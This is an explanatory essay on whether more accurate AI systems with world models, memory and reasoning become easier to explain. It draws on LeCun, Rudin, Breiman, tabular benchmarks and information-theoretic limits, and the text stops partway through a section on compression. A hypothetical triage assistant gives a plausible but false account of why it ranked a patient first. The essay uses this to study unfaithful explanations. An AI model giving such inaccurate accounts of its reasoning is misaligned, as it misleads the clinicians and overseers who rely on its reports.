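# Accuracy and explainability in AI systems with world models, persistent memory and reasoning

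## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainability is a broad term for how well people can learn why an AI system gave a particular output. It matters most when someone has to act on the output or answer for it, as a doctor, judge or plant engineer does. The systems that now do best on hard tasks are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs are right. People don't choose these numbers individually and can't read the reasons for an output directly from them.

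Some people expect AI systems to explain their answers better as they become more accurate. They think that a system that predicts well in unfamiliar situations must have some model of how the world works, and that if it also remembers what it has encountered and reasons its way to its answers, it has reasons it could give. Other people expect explanations to get worse as the systems improve. This disagreement resembles an older dispute over whether simple predictive models can match complex ones, but it concerns systems with world models, persistent memory and reasoning, which the earlier models mostly lacked.

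### Accuracy, world models, memory and reasoning

Accuracy means how often a system's predictions or answers are right, including in situations that its training did not cover. Testing only ordinary cases can make a system seem more accurate than it is. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model (a network that learns by predicting text) that researchers at Harvard and MIT found could give nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan. When they blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed.

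A world model is a system's internal representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it changes, which the system uses to predict what will follow from an event or an action. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. The computer scientist Yann LeCun gives a modern version of the idea in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. His formula is "state, action, next state", meaning that the model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the state that would result.

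Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. According to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated video frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. Strong results under one meaning may be weak evidence of strong results under the other.

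Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can check. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with a neural network for a controller. The world is a living room, in some state w. A camera, α, turns the room into images. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the images into internal activity, and the rest of the network turns that activity into motor commands. Now take a much simpler description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and write φ(w) for it. The network contains this floor-plan model if some simple function g can read the position off the internal activity:

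g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In practice g is often linear, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, and the equation holds only approximately. Li and colleagues call the model "learned" only if no function as simple as g can compute the position directly from the camera images, since otherwise the network would have contributed nothing. They also do not infer a world model from performance. A program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game. Their definition requires less than LeCun's formula in one respect, because it covers only the current state of the world and not predictions about actions.

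Persistent memory is information that a system keeps from one task or session to the next. A language model does not have it automatically. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, a 2023 model, which states that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience" once in use. Developers can add memory by storing notes or records outside the network and feeding them back in later.

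Reasoning means working out an answer through intermediate steps. A language model can write these steps before it answers, as text called a chain of thought (CoT). A network can also do intermediate computation in its numerical states without writing it as text, which researchers call latent reasoning. Unlike a chain of thought, latent reasoning is unreadable without special tools.

### Four meanings of "explainable"

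In a hypothetical emergency department, an AI triage assistant ranks eleven waiting patients and puts a 61-year-old woman first. A nurse asks why. The assistant answers that the woman has a low oxygen level and chest pain. Both facts are in her record.

Suppose the hospital's engineers then rerun the ranking with different details changed. She stays first when they set her oxygen level to normal, when they delete the chest pain, and when they delete both details. When they change "arrived by ambulance" to "walked in", she drops to seventh. The assistant had ranked her by how she arrived, and the two details it gave in its answer made no difference to her rank.

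An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not it is true, and faithful if it names what produced the output. The answer is plausible, since an experienced nurse would probably have given the same two reasons, but it is not faithful. "She came by ambulance" would have been faithful, but the nurse might well have found it a poor reason for putting anybody first.

Simulatability is whether a person can predict what the system will do, from its design or from its explanation. To test it, the engineers could give the nurse the assistant's answer, show her tomorrow's patients and ask whom the assistant will put first. Her score will depend on who turns up. If nearly everyone who comes by ambulance also has low oxygen, she will guess right on most days with a false idea of how the ranking works, and she will go wrong on the day an ambulance brings in a sprained ankle. (Researchers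 also measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which a simplified explanation gives the same output as the system.)

Mechanistic interpretability means explaining a network by finding the internal parts and steps that compute its output. The engineers might find a group of units in the assistant's network that respond to ambulance arrivals, and show that switching the group off changes the ranking. They would have learned something true about the assistant, but it might be of little use to the nurse at the desk, particularly if the full account included several thousand such groups.

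None of these tests shows whether the ranking was right. People who come by ambulance are often very ill, and the woman may have been the sickest person in the room. So an assistant can be accurate while its explanations are unfaithful, and an upgrade that improved its ranking and made its answers more fluent could leave its explanations just as unfaithful. Anyone who claims that accuracy brings explainability therefore has to say which of the four they expect to improve.

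### LeCun's list of abilities

LeCun includes world models, memory and reasoning in his description of the systems he wants to build. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard, he asked for systems that learn world models from sensory input, have persistent memory, can plan actions, and are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". (Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour.) His February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, lists reasoning as a separate item. He left Meta to found AMI Labs (short for Advanced Machine Intelligence) to pursue this programme, and the company describes its goal in nearly the same words.

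The slides of his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), list four kinds of memory: factual, working, episodic and procedural. In psychology, factual memory is for facts, working memory for what the current task requires, episodic memory for particular past events, and procedural memory for how to do things. Working memory normally lasts only as long as the task, so only the other three fit the definition of persistent memory given above.

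LeCun bases his case for control on how the system would choose its actions. A perception module uses sensor data and memory to represent the current state of the world. The world model predicts where each candidate sequence of actions would lead. A search procedure then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost. One part of the cost measures distance from the goal, and another part, the guardrails, penalises predicted states that the designers have marked as unsafe. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which in his view act without being able to predict the effects. He told his audience that acting without this ability "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

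That is a promise about control, and control does not require explanation. A lift's speed governor, for example, protects passengers who have never heard of it. LeCun lists controllability and safety among the properties of his systems, but not explainability. Some of what he says even counts against explainability. He wants the search for a good plan to take place in "an abstract continuous representation space" rather than in language. This is latent reasoning, which leaves no chain of thought to read. At Brown he illustrated planning with a trip from his New York office to Paris: get to the airport, go down to the street, find a taxi. He described these steps in English for the audience, but the system would work on lists of numbers.

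In the conversation with Manyika, he also says that machine learning can give science predictive models that are accurate enough to use and much faster than traditional ones, but are "not necessarily models that explain anything". He means explaining nature, such as the behaviour of a turbulent fluid, rather than explaining the network. Still, the remark suggests that he doesn't think good prediction automatically brings understanding.

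### Who connects world models with interpretability

Others do make the connection. Quanta Magazine suggests that robust and verifiable world models could make AI systems more interpretable, among other benefits. The claim closest to LeCun's company comes from its healthcare partner, Nabla, which sells an AI assistant for clinicians. Nabla (2025) announced that world models would enable "deterministic, auditable decision-making", and Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026) repeat the phrase in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, which also promises persistent memory and reasoning. They have a commercial interest in saying so. LeCun is an investor in Nabla, and the 2025 announcement also said that Nabla's chief executive was leaving to run AMI Labs. In that announcement, LeCun praises Nabla's attention to safety but does not mention auditing.

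The claim is also weaker than it may sound. A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input, which helps an auditor rerun a case, but the reasons it gives can still be false. A deterministic triage assistant would put the woman first and give the same false reason every time.

Researchers tend to treat the connection between accuracy and explainability as something to build in. According to *Active Inference* (2026), many proposed world models are "explainable" because their architecture is transparent. Their designers laid out separate parts for, say, the system's beliefs and its preferences, so a person can inspect each. Because this explainability comes from the layout, it gives no reason to expect that it will increase with accuracy. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose checking AI systems against a formal safety specification,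 which they say might require the ability to offer "explanations" for actions.

The proposal nearest to the hopeful view is the "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model would generate causal hypotheses, each a set of statements about the world and the direct causal links between them. A second network would use these hypotheses to estimate the probability of an answer. For hard questions, the system would spend extra computing time producing short explanations, selected because they reduce the prediction's uncertainty. The explanations would then help make the system accurate. Scientist AI is still a design, however, and selecting explanations for brevity and reduced uncertainty does not guarantee that a person could follow them.

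Many researchers report the opposite about current world models. *From Digital Twins to World Models* (2026) says they tend to act as black boxes, which makes their failures hard for engineers to diagnose. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that large language models arguably already have a very good world model, but "we don't really understand how it's doing it". *TACIT* (2026) describes a trade-off between explainability and generalisation. Its system solves mazes through a series of intermediate images that people can inspect. It says world models that work in abstract numerical spaces may generalise better, but stay opaque without extensive probing (training a simple function to read a chosen fact off a network's internal activity).

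A further doubt comes from safety engineering. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that a model may learn that poor visibility is associated with more collisions. But an engineer who has to justify putting a self-driving car on the road needs to know how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse, and under which assumptions the car was safe to begin with. World models are not typically designed to make either explicit, however well they predict.

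### The two arguments

Written out in full, the hopeful argument has five premises.

1. Accurate prediction in new situations requires a world model.
2. People can read that model, because it uses concepts that they share.
3. Written reasoning shows how the system reached its answer.
4. Memory records what a decision rested on.
5. A more capable system describes itself more accurately.

If all five premises hold, systems should become easier to explain as they become more accurate. The first two support this claim only together, because accurate systems must need world models and people must be able to read them. If both hold, they would make mechanistic interpretability possible, and perhaps simulatability if the model is simple enough for a person to run in their head. The premises about written reasoning, memory and self-description could each hold or fail independently. They depend mostly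 on faithfulness, which the triage assistant's account of itself lacked.

The argument needs a single meaning of "world model" that makes both of its first two premises true, but the meaning can shift between them. On LeCun's formula, a world model is anything that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. It is easy to believe that accurate systems need a world model in this sense, but the formula doesn't settle whether people can read it. Li and colleagues cite an earlier paper, on a network that tracked the board in the game Othello, which defined a world model as simple, interpretable and controllable. People can read such a model by definition, but it is then harder to explain why accurate prediction should require one.

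A mathematical result shows how far apart the two can be. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, imagine a world with hidden variables z, such as an object's position, velocity and colour, which a network sees only through scrambled observations. Their training method, LeJEPA, pushes the network to represent two views of the same thing similarly, while keeping its representations as a whole in the shape of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). They prove that if the hidden variables are themselves independent and Gaussian, and change by a simple linear rule plus noise, the best possible representation is

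h(z) = Qz

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The network recovers everything about the hidden variables. A rotation, however, can blend position with colour in every single coordinate, so a person who looked at one coordinate might see neither. Klindt and colleagues also prove that planning in the rotated coordinates works exactly as well as planning in the true ones, provided that the costs do not change under rotation. In this setting, then, good performance gives no push towards the coordinates that a person would have chosen, and someone who wants to find "position" has to know to look for it.

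The opposing argument is that any brief account of a complex system must omit something, so the more a system's accuracy depends on its complexity, the more an account that a person can follow will leave out. A stronger system also needs fewer visible steps to reach an answer, so the written record of its work can get shorter as the system improves.

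## Accuracy and simplicity in small predictive models

Long before anyone argued about world models, statisticians disagreed about whether a model must be complicated to predict well. They were arguing about small models that predict one outcome from a table. Each row of the table is a case, such as a patient, and each column is a fact about the case, such as age or blood pressure. The model combines these facts into a prediction, such as whether the patient will survive. The opposing argument assumes that accuracy depends on complexity, and researchers can test that assumption on models of this size.

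Some of these models are readable. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the columns, and a linear model multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. A person can work through a small one by hand, which makes it simulatable. The explanation is also faithful, because it is the model itself. A random forest grows a hundred or so trees on slightly different versions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. A person could read any one tree but could not follow how the vote combines them all. Researchers call such models black boxes, as they do neural networks.

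### Breiman's dilemma and the DARPA chart

The best-known statement of the trade-off is in Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, had helped to develop both decision trees and random forests. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He had seen the value of an interpretable model in the 1970s, when he showed a large tree to a room of Colorado judges to explain why criminal cases in the state took so long. On his way out, he heard one judge tell another that he had always known District N was the slow one.

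Breiman called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler is better. He wrote, "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." His main evidence was that forests made fewer errors than single trees in all ten datasets he used to compare them. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% in recognising printed letters, from 5.9% to 2.9% in classifying breast tumours, and only from 25.3% to 24.2% in predicting diabetes.

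This is good evidence that forests beat trees built by one method, CART, which Breiman and colleagues had published in 1984. It is weaker evidence about readable models in general, because he did not test the best possible readable model. Faced with the dilemma, he advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

Fifteen years later, in 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable AI with a chart that plotted types of model by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was highest for accuracy and lowest for explainability, decision trees were at the opposite end, and the other methods lay roughly on a slope between them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called the idea that this trade-off is necessary a "myth" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High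 Stakes Decisions* (2018). She reproduced the chart and pointed out that its axes had no units. The chart illustrated a widely held belief rather than experimental results. Rudin also asked whether it would be fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 and conclude that readable models are less accurate.

### Rudin's reply

Her fullest explanation of why the trade-off should often disappear is in Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, and it uses an idea of Breiman's own. He had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and he named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one incident. The Rashomon set is the collection of all these models. If f* is the model with the lowest error and ε is a small margin, the set contains every model f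 for which

error(f) ≤ error(f*) + ε

Rudin argues that noise makes this set larger. In a noisy problem, two cases with identical data, such as two patients with the same record, can have different outcomes. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next, so a flexible model fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new cases. The analyst has to use a simpler class of models, and a larger fraction of the models in that class perform about equally well. A simple function can usually approximate a complicated one, so if the set is large, some of its members are probably simple.

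In an invented example of this effect, a dental clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. It records whether each patient has missed one before, whether they booked more than a month ahead, and whether they have the first slot of the day. These three yes-or-no columns give eight kinds of patient, which we assume are equally common. A rule predicts "will miss" or "will come" for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the patients who will miss are those who have missed before, except those who booked a month ahead or less and have the first slot. The short rule "missed before, will miss again" is then wrong about one of the eight kinds.

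Without noise, the full rule makes no errors and the short rule is wrong 12.5% of the time. Now suppose that illness, late buses and so on make 30% of patients of every kind do the opposite of the pattern. The full rule is now wrong 30% of the time. The short rule is wrong about 30% of the patients in seven kinds and 70% of those in the eighth:

(7/8 × 30%) + (1/8 × 70%) = 35%

The gap has shrunk from 12.5 points to 5. With a margin of 5 points, the Rashomon set grows from one rule without noise to nine with noise, including the short rule.

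The clinic also has to learn the rule from its records. Suppose it has forty past appointments, five for each kind of patient, and predicts whatever most of the five did. For any given kind, it has about a 16% chance of learning the wrong prediction. The full rule learned this way has an expected error of about 36.5%, so it is no longer more accurate than the short rule.

The short rule was in the set only because the true pattern was nearly that simple. If patients missed their appointments exactly when an odd number of the three columns were "yes", noise would still enlarge the set to nine rules, but all nine would need all three columns, because a rule that used only one or two would be wrong half the time. Rudin herself sets the condition that the simpler functions must be able to represent the complex ones well enough. Her argument gives a reason to look for a simple model in noisy data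 and to expect to find one, but it can't guarantee that one exists.

The Rashomon effect also limits what a readable model can explain. Breiman illustrated the effect with three linear equations whose errors might be within 1% of one another. Each used about five of the same thirty columns, and hardly any column appeared in more than one equation. The weights in any one of these equations faithfully explain its own predictions, but they don't show which columns matter in the world, because an equally accurate equation would use others.

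Rudin thinks Breiman saw a dilemma partly because he compared forests with models that were too crude. A linear model treats the step from age 20 to 30 the same as the step from 70 to 80, and CART builds a tree one question at a time without searching for the best whole tree. Computers in 1984 could hardly have done better, but modern ones can find the best small tree for many datasets in seconds or minutes. Rudin changed her own mind because of her work on New York's electricity grid, where her team tried to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. The records were noisy and went back to the 1880s, and complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. But the engineers could understand the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team find problems in the data.

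### The asthma rule

The best-known case of people correcting a model because they could read it comes from a 1990s project in which American researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit those patients and treat the rest at home. The researchers scored their models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A neural network reached about 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

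The researchers had also trained a readable, rule-based system on the same data, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They also knew that the data showed the reverse because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that kept them alive.

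The neural network was trained on the same records and had probably learned the same pattern. The team could have looked for that pattern, but they worried that the network had learned others that no rule had revealed, so they decided not to use the network on patients. They chose a model that doctors could inspect, although its AUC was about nine points lower.

In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had worked on the original project, went back to the pneumonia data with colleagues to see whether they still had to make that sacrifice. They used a generalised additive model, which replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve:

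score = β₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The model also included terms for selected pairs of columns. A doctor can view each curve as a graph, however jagged it is. On 46 columns of data from about 14,000 patients, this readable model was at least as accurate as a black-box random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846. Logistic regression reached 0.843, higher than in the other round, so the two rounds are not directly comparable.

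The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that the doctors could see. They could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph so that asthma raised the risk. Because the model only adds its terms together, the other graphs would stay the same. In a neural network, information about asthma may be spread over many internal values, with no single term to correct.

An accuracy test would not have found the problem. Patients with asthma in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. The pattern held under existing care, but using it to change that care would have been dangerous. Zou raises the same difficulty about visibility and collisions. The readable model showed the rule linking asthma to low risk, but the rule didn't include intensive care, so the explanation came from the doctors.

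### Comparisons across many datasets

A single hospital dataset can't show how often readable models are as accurate as black boxes. Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared the two on 90 datasets, each with a yes-or-no outcome. For each dataset they trained three kinds of readable model (a decision tree, a logistic regression and a list of rules) and limited each to seven parts, reasoning that people can hold about seven items in mind. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks, support vector machines (which draw a curved boundary between the two outcomes) and very large versions of the readable models. The researchers trained the models on three quarters of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

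The best black box beat the best readable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). The gap was small on most of them and very large on a few. On a few others, the readable model won by a wide margin. Readability therefore came with lower accuracy on average, but the average gap did not reliably predict the gap on a particular dataset.

The study's design probably made the gap look larger. The team picked the best model of each kind by its results on the test data, and they had more black boxes to pick from. The limit of seven parts also excluded models like the additive one for pneumonia, which has a curve for every column. Their result is therefore about very short models, while Rudin's claim covers any model that fits on a sheet of paper.

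The team also trained the readable models on the best black box's predictions instead of the real outcomes. This made the readable models slightly more accurate on average, possibly because the black box had already filtered out some of the noise.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested a much wider range of readable methods, sixteen in all, on 216 datasets. They didn't include any black boxes, so their results don't show whether readable methods can match them. When the task was to predict a number, the more flexible methods clearly did best. Explainable boosting machines, additive models of the kind used for pneumonia, ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models came near the bottom. When the task was to choose between two outcomes, the methods' results overlapped so much that the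 only stable differences they found were a slight lead for the boosting machines and poor results for naive Bayes, an old method.

A harder test used data whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in training. For numerical predictions, the boosting machines and symbolic regression stayed near the top. Decision trees and polynomial models (linear models with added squares and products of columns) lost some of the accuracy their complexity had added and fell in the ranking, while simpler linear models with a penalty on the number of columns held up better.

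Billa and colleagues' results also qualify Rudin's point about CART. In their benchmark, trees optimised with better search were much smaller than ordinary ones, and so easier to read, but they were no more accurate (if anything, slightly less) and took up to a hundred times as long to train.

Comparisons with strong black boxes give mixed results. On a large health survey, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an explainable boosting machine and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large neural network pretrained for use on tables. The boosting machine took a tenth of a second to make predictions for about 88,000 people, while TabICL took about nineteen minutes. The readable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched XGBoost, a popular black box built from many trees, on some datasets and fell slightly below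 it on several others. Black boxes are also improving. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN, another pretrained network for tables, averaged 0.854 on 49 datasets, against 0.828 for XGBoost. A readable model that equals XGBoost may therefore still be less accurate than the newest black boxes, although the explainable boosting machine nearly matched TabICL on the health survey.

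### Whether people understand the readable models

All these comparisons assume that trees and linear models are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* with two surveys of 168 people each. In one, people working in schools saw models that predicted which Portuguese pupils would fail their final year. In the other, people working in property saw models that predicted whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000.

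Each person saw one readable model, either a tree diagram or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest. Some saw the forest with a SHAP chart, which divides the credit for a particular prediction among the columns. Everyone also saw the columns ranked by importance to the model as a whole. They then had to predict the model's output for a new pupil or house, a test of simulatability, and name the column that mattered most to the model.

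Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task in either survey. People also rated the readable models as more confusing. The tree diagram seems to have misled them, because many thought the question at the top, or one at the bottom, was the most important. In the school survey, 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree correctly chose the pupil's first-year grade as the most important, compared with 87 of the 91 who saw the forest with its SHAP chart.

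These results count against the idea that a model is explainable just because it belongs to a readable family. They are weaker evidence that people can simulate black boxes as well as readable models. Each person made only one prediction per model, from a pool of four pupils or houses, and so few questions could miss a real difference. Like the nurse in the triage example, someone could also guess right about ordinary cases from the ranking alone. A tree diagram is more useful for unusual cases, where a guess based on the ranking may be wrong but following the branches still gives the model's answer.

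Bell and colleagues also measured accuracy as the share of correct predictions. The best black box beat the best readable model by only one point in each survey, 89% to 88%. But tax assessors have time to inspect only a quarter of the houses, so the relevant measure for them is the share of the top-ranked quarter that is actually expensive. By that measure, the best black box led by seven points in the housing results.

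| Housing model | Type | Share of all predictions correct | Share correct in the top quarter | Shown to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | 0.89 | 0.85 | No |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.89 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Decision tree | Readable | 0.86 | 0.78 | Yes |
| Linear regression (lasso) | Readable | 0.87 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.88 | 0.75 | No |

Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate and the most explainable models, but their surveys don't show that any one model was both the most explainable and seven points more accurate. XGBoost had the seven-point lead, and survey participants never saw it. They saw the forest, which was no better than the tree at picking out the top quarter.

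### Columns that already mean something

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns people chose for their meaning. The doctors could object to the asthma rule because they already knew what "asthma" meant. The model was readable mostly because of what people had chosen to record.

A digital photograph is a grid of brightness values, with no such columns. A short decision tree for photographs would test whether, say, the 4,017th pixel is brighter than some threshold. Anyone could follow the tree by hand and still not know why it classified a photograph as a chair. One of Breiman's ten datasets consisted of images of handwritten digits from postal codes, each stored as 256 pixels. The gap in error rate between the single tree and the forest, in percentage points, was wider on this dataset than on the other nine. The tree misclassified 17.1% of the digits, the forest 6.2%,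 and a neural network built specially for the task 5.1%.

Rudin makes much the same distinction. She counts vision and language as problems with little noise, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, and accepts that extremely complex neural networks dominate both. When there is little noise, the Rashomon set may be small, and a simple function of the raw pixels or words is unlikely to be nearly as accurate as the best model. A robot that plans its movements from camera images faces the same difficulty. Her reply to Breiman therefore doesn't apply to the systems LeCun wants to build. They would have to form their own equivalents of "asthma" or "age" from raw input before anyone could read a rule that uses them.

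## What accuracy a simpler explanation gives up

The opposing argument, that a short account of a complex system must leave things out, applies even when the system's data has meaningful columns. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives a reason to expect the loss to grow. Researchers have repeatedly found that too much information overwhelms readers of an explanation. If this limits the length of a useful explanation, each one must leave out more of the model as models grow.

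Attaching a simplified explanation to a system leaves the system's answers as accurate as before. The only loss is in fidelity, or how often the explanation matches the system. Accuracy can suffer if people act on the explanation instead of the system's answers, or if engineers build a simpler system because it will be easier to explain. Even then, accuracy may not fall if the Rashomon set (the models that are about as accurate as the best one) contains a simple model.

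### A rule that agrees on seven inputs out of eight

In an invented example, an office door has an electronic lock with three inputs: whether the visitor's badge is valid (A), whether a guard is on duty (B) and whether the alarm is on (C). The lock opens, which we write as output 1, when A holds and either B holds or C does not:

f = A and (B or not C)

Most people who work there would say the lock opens if your badge is valid. This simpler rule, "1 when A holds", ignores two of the inputs.

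| Badge valid (A) | Guard on duty (B) | Alarm on (C) | Number of inputs | Lock | "1 when A holds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rule agrees with the lock on seven of the eight inputs, so its fidelity is 87.5% if all eight are equally common. But some inputs may be more common than others. If a cleaner with a valid badge always comes at night, when the alarm is on and the guard has gone home, the rule will wrongly predict every time that the door opens, so its fidelity for her visits is zero.

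High fidelity can also be cheap. The lock stays shut on five of the eight inputs, so "it never opens" has a fidelity of 62.5%, although it explains nothing. Some researchers therefore use Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On this measure "it never opens" scores 0. The badge rule scores (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75.

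Suppose a visitor with an expired badge asks why the door didn't open. "Your badge isn't valid" is a complete answer, because the lock stays shut for all four input combinations where A is absent. Every decision this lock makes can be explained exactly with at most two of the three inputs. A valid badge and a guard are enough to open it, and so are a valid badge and a silent alarm. If the alarm is on and there is no guard, it stays shut whether or not the badge is valid. But an exact description of the whole lock needs all three inputs, since each sometimes changes the output.

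So each decision can have a short, exact explanation even when the system as a whole has none, but that explanation covers only some cases. The visitor with the expired badge hasn't learned what will happen once she renews it. To predict the lock's behavior in general, she would need all the separate explanations, which together amount to the full rule.

### What information theory proves

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns the argument into mathematics. He treats an explanation of a system f as another function g that approximates it, and measures the complexity of g by its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. He proves that if

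K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f must differ on at least one input. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose g gave the same output as f on every input. Then they would be the same function, and the short program for g would also compute f. But K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so there can't be a shorter one.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, so it is certain but limited in what it can establish. It guarantees that the two functions differ on at least one input, perhaps out of billions, but not how often they differ or how badly. Rao also derives a lower bound on the worst error, but this is only the smallest possible change to any single output, which is one wrong answer for the lock and could be a tiny fraction of a degree for a system that predicts temperatures. Rao concludes that no regulator can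 have unrestricted capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible error all at once. The theorem isn't enough to support that conclusion, since many regulators would call one wrong input in a billion negligible.

K(f) also doesn't have to grow with the size of the network. If a network with a billion weights learned to add whole numbers perfectly, a one-line program could compute the same function, and "it adds them" would be a perfect explanation. This weakens Sarkar's argument, which measures what an explanation loses relative to the number of parameters in the model. Sarkar himself points out that physicists can model many aspects of fluids with equations that ignore individual particles. Those equations still predict the flow despite leaving out an enormous amount of detail.

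The loss of accuracy is large when a system's outputs follow no pattern. A random yes-or-no function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has an output for each of the 2²⁰ combinations of inputs, and the only full description is essentially a list of those outputs, about a million bits long. A slightly shorter program could store nearly the whole list and be wrong only on the few combinations it omitted. Rao is therefore wrong to claim that any explanation even slightly shorter than the list will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations.

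His counting argument does work for much shorter explanations. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ functions have programs of k bits or fewer. The chance that a given one of them matches a random function of n inputs on at least three quarters of its outputs is no more than e^(−2ⁿ/8). The product of these two numbers is tiny as long as k is below about 18% of the length of the list, or about 189,000 bits here. Any explanation a person would read is far shorter than that, so it would almost certainly be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

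An AI system that is accurate in unfamiliar situations must have found some pattern that extends from its training cases to new ones. It therefore can't be as hard to simplify as a random function, where knowing half the outputs doesn't help anyone guess the rest. The pattern might still be too long for anyone to read.

### Laws, models and Bonini's paradox

Philosophers and scientists noticed a similar conflict in theories that people wrote by hand. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the laws with the most explanatory power are not literally true. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies from their masses and the distance between them, but the total force is different if the bodies also carry an electric charge. Cartwright argued that a physicist can make the law true by adding qualifications, but it then loses the generality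 that let it explain so much.

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that a model of an animal population cannot be as general, as realistic and as precise as possible at once, so its maker has to sacrifice something. He rejected a model that included everything because nobody could measure all its quantities or solve its equations, and the solutions would mean nothing to us even if we had them. Machine learning has greatly reduced the first two obstacles, because training can fit billions of numbers to data and computers can do the arithmetic, but the result may still mean nothing to us.

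As a model of a complex system becomes more complete, it becomes as hard to understand as the system itself. This is called Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who simulated a business firm on a computer in the early 1960s. A manager who commissions a fully realistic simulation because she doesn't understand her firm won't understand the simulation either.

These precedents make the trade-off plausible, but they don't show that every gain in accuracy reduces understanding. For centuries astronomers predicted the positions of the planets with epicycles, small circles whose centres moved along larger ones around the Earth. Sarkar uses them as an example of a model that was highly accurate, came with a satisfying explanation and was wrong. Newton's theory predicted the planets' positions better, using a few laws that also covered tides and falling objects.

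### Better prediction as better compression

Newton's success suggests a reply to the trade-off argument. Better prediction is better compression, so a more accurate system should have found a shorter account of the world. The link between prediction and compression is a standard result in information theory. If a model gives probability p to whatever comes next, a suitable code can record it in about

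−log₂ p bits

A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits to encode each word. A model that always gives it 1/2 needs 1 bit, so its compressed text is a third as long.

But anyone who wants to unpack the text also needs the model, so the full length is

bits for the model + bits for the data, given the model

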